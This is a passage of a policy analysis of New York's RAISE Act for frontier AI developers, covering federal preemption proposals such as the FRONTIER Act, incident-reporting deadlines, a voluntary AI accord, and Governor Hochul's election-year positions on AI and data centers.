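The equivalence test would exclude some proposals, such as Representatives Lieu and Moran's kill switch bill, because DIGIT could hardly treat the bill's 15-day deadline as equivalent to 72 hours.

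Because a guidance document is enough under the clause, a developer could violate state law by missing a voluntary federal deadline. Suppose the Super Intelligence Force, the White House group that Trump created in October, published voluntary guidance asking developers to report catastrophic incidents within 48 hours. DIGIT could designate that guidance, and a developer could choose to follow it instead of New York's rule. If the developer then reported an incident after 60 hours, it would violate the RAISE Act, even though it broke no federal law and met New York's ordinary deadline.

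This clause is an accommodation that New York controls, because DIGIT may decline to designate a federal rule. Preemption would take that choice away.

### Congress and the White House in early December

Congress has considered several ways to override state AI laws. The two November 29 Broadband Breakfast articles on CCIA and EPIC cover most of this history, and Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes the House draft from June.

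| Proposal | Effect on state laws | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in a 2025 budget bill | No state AI regulation for 10 years | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025 |
| House discussion draft, June 2026 | No state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years | 203 state legislators opposed a three-year freeze |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced July 23, 2026 | No "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting | Its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it |
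| The rewrite outlined on November 19, 2026 | Only state laws weaker than the federal law would give way | No full text yet |

The original FRONTIER Act would have threatened most of the RAISE Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote it for developers that train models above 10^26 operations, the same threshold as New York's. Its ban would probably have displaced New York's frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, although lawyers could have argued about whether duties New York had already enacted were "new". Registration and a shutdown power do not fit clearly into any of the three forbidden categories, so New York might have been able to keep registration and add a shutdown power.

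Trahan's rewrite would set a federal minimum and let states go further, an approach known as floor preemption. This would be much better for New York, but it leaves the difficult question of how to compare a state law with the federal one. For example, the final federal law might require outside audits and give developers five days to report an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours but doesn't require audits. A court that compared the laws one duty at a time would uphold New York's deadline, but a court that compared them as a whole might find the federal law more protective and rule that it displaces New York's.

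The rewrite may also lose its Republican sponsor, Obernolte. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that he had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The rewrite would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They are unlikely to pass the sweeping override of state AI laws that the White House wants. But if they passed their own bill and Trump vetoed it, they would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to overturn the veto. The RAISE Act will most likely take effect in the next few months with no federal law to displace it.

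Trump had not softened his position. On November 20 he warned that the United States could fall behind China if a political backlash stopped data center construction, according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*. He also threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that built data centers abroad.

At a December 3 meeting with US officials, signers of the administration's voluntary AI accord agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord calls for more auditing than New York does, but it is voluntary, while the RAISE Act carries penalties. The two could also reinforce each other, because if a company promised in its framework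 to use the accord's auditor and then did not, James could seek a penalty.

### Hochul's position in an election year

Hochul attacked Trump's record on AI six weeks before she was up for reelection. AI was a good issue for a Democrat. About three-quarters of voters nationally opposed a new data center in their community, WFTV reported, and Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. This opposition helps explain why Hochul campaigned on her data center moratorium.

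The election helps explain Hochul's timing and tone, but not the law itself. She signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, before she turned against data centers, and its main duties were settled by March. A governor interested only in a campaign issue would also have had little reason to weaken the bill first. The kill switch remark fits the political explanation better, because it drew attention without committing her to anything.

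Hochul's November veto of the AI warning bill is harder to explain as an attempt to win votes, since she issued it after the election and the legislature had passed the bill almost unanimously. Two of the bill's sponsors had acted after Meta's AI falsely linked them to sexual harassment allegations. WXXI News reported that Netflix and the Motion Picture Association joined technology companies in lobbying against the bill. Critics can reasonably ask whether Hochul listened to the industry once the campaign was over.

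Her free-speech objection to that bill applies less to the RAISE Act, which requires a few large companies to provide information about their own safety practices. A developer suing New York might quote her veto message, but a governor's doubts about one bill would carry little legal weight in a case about another.

Hochul has until the end of December to sign or veto the legislature's stricter data center moratorium, which also covers smaller facilities. According to WAMC, technology companies can more or less accept her version but strongly oppose the legislature's.
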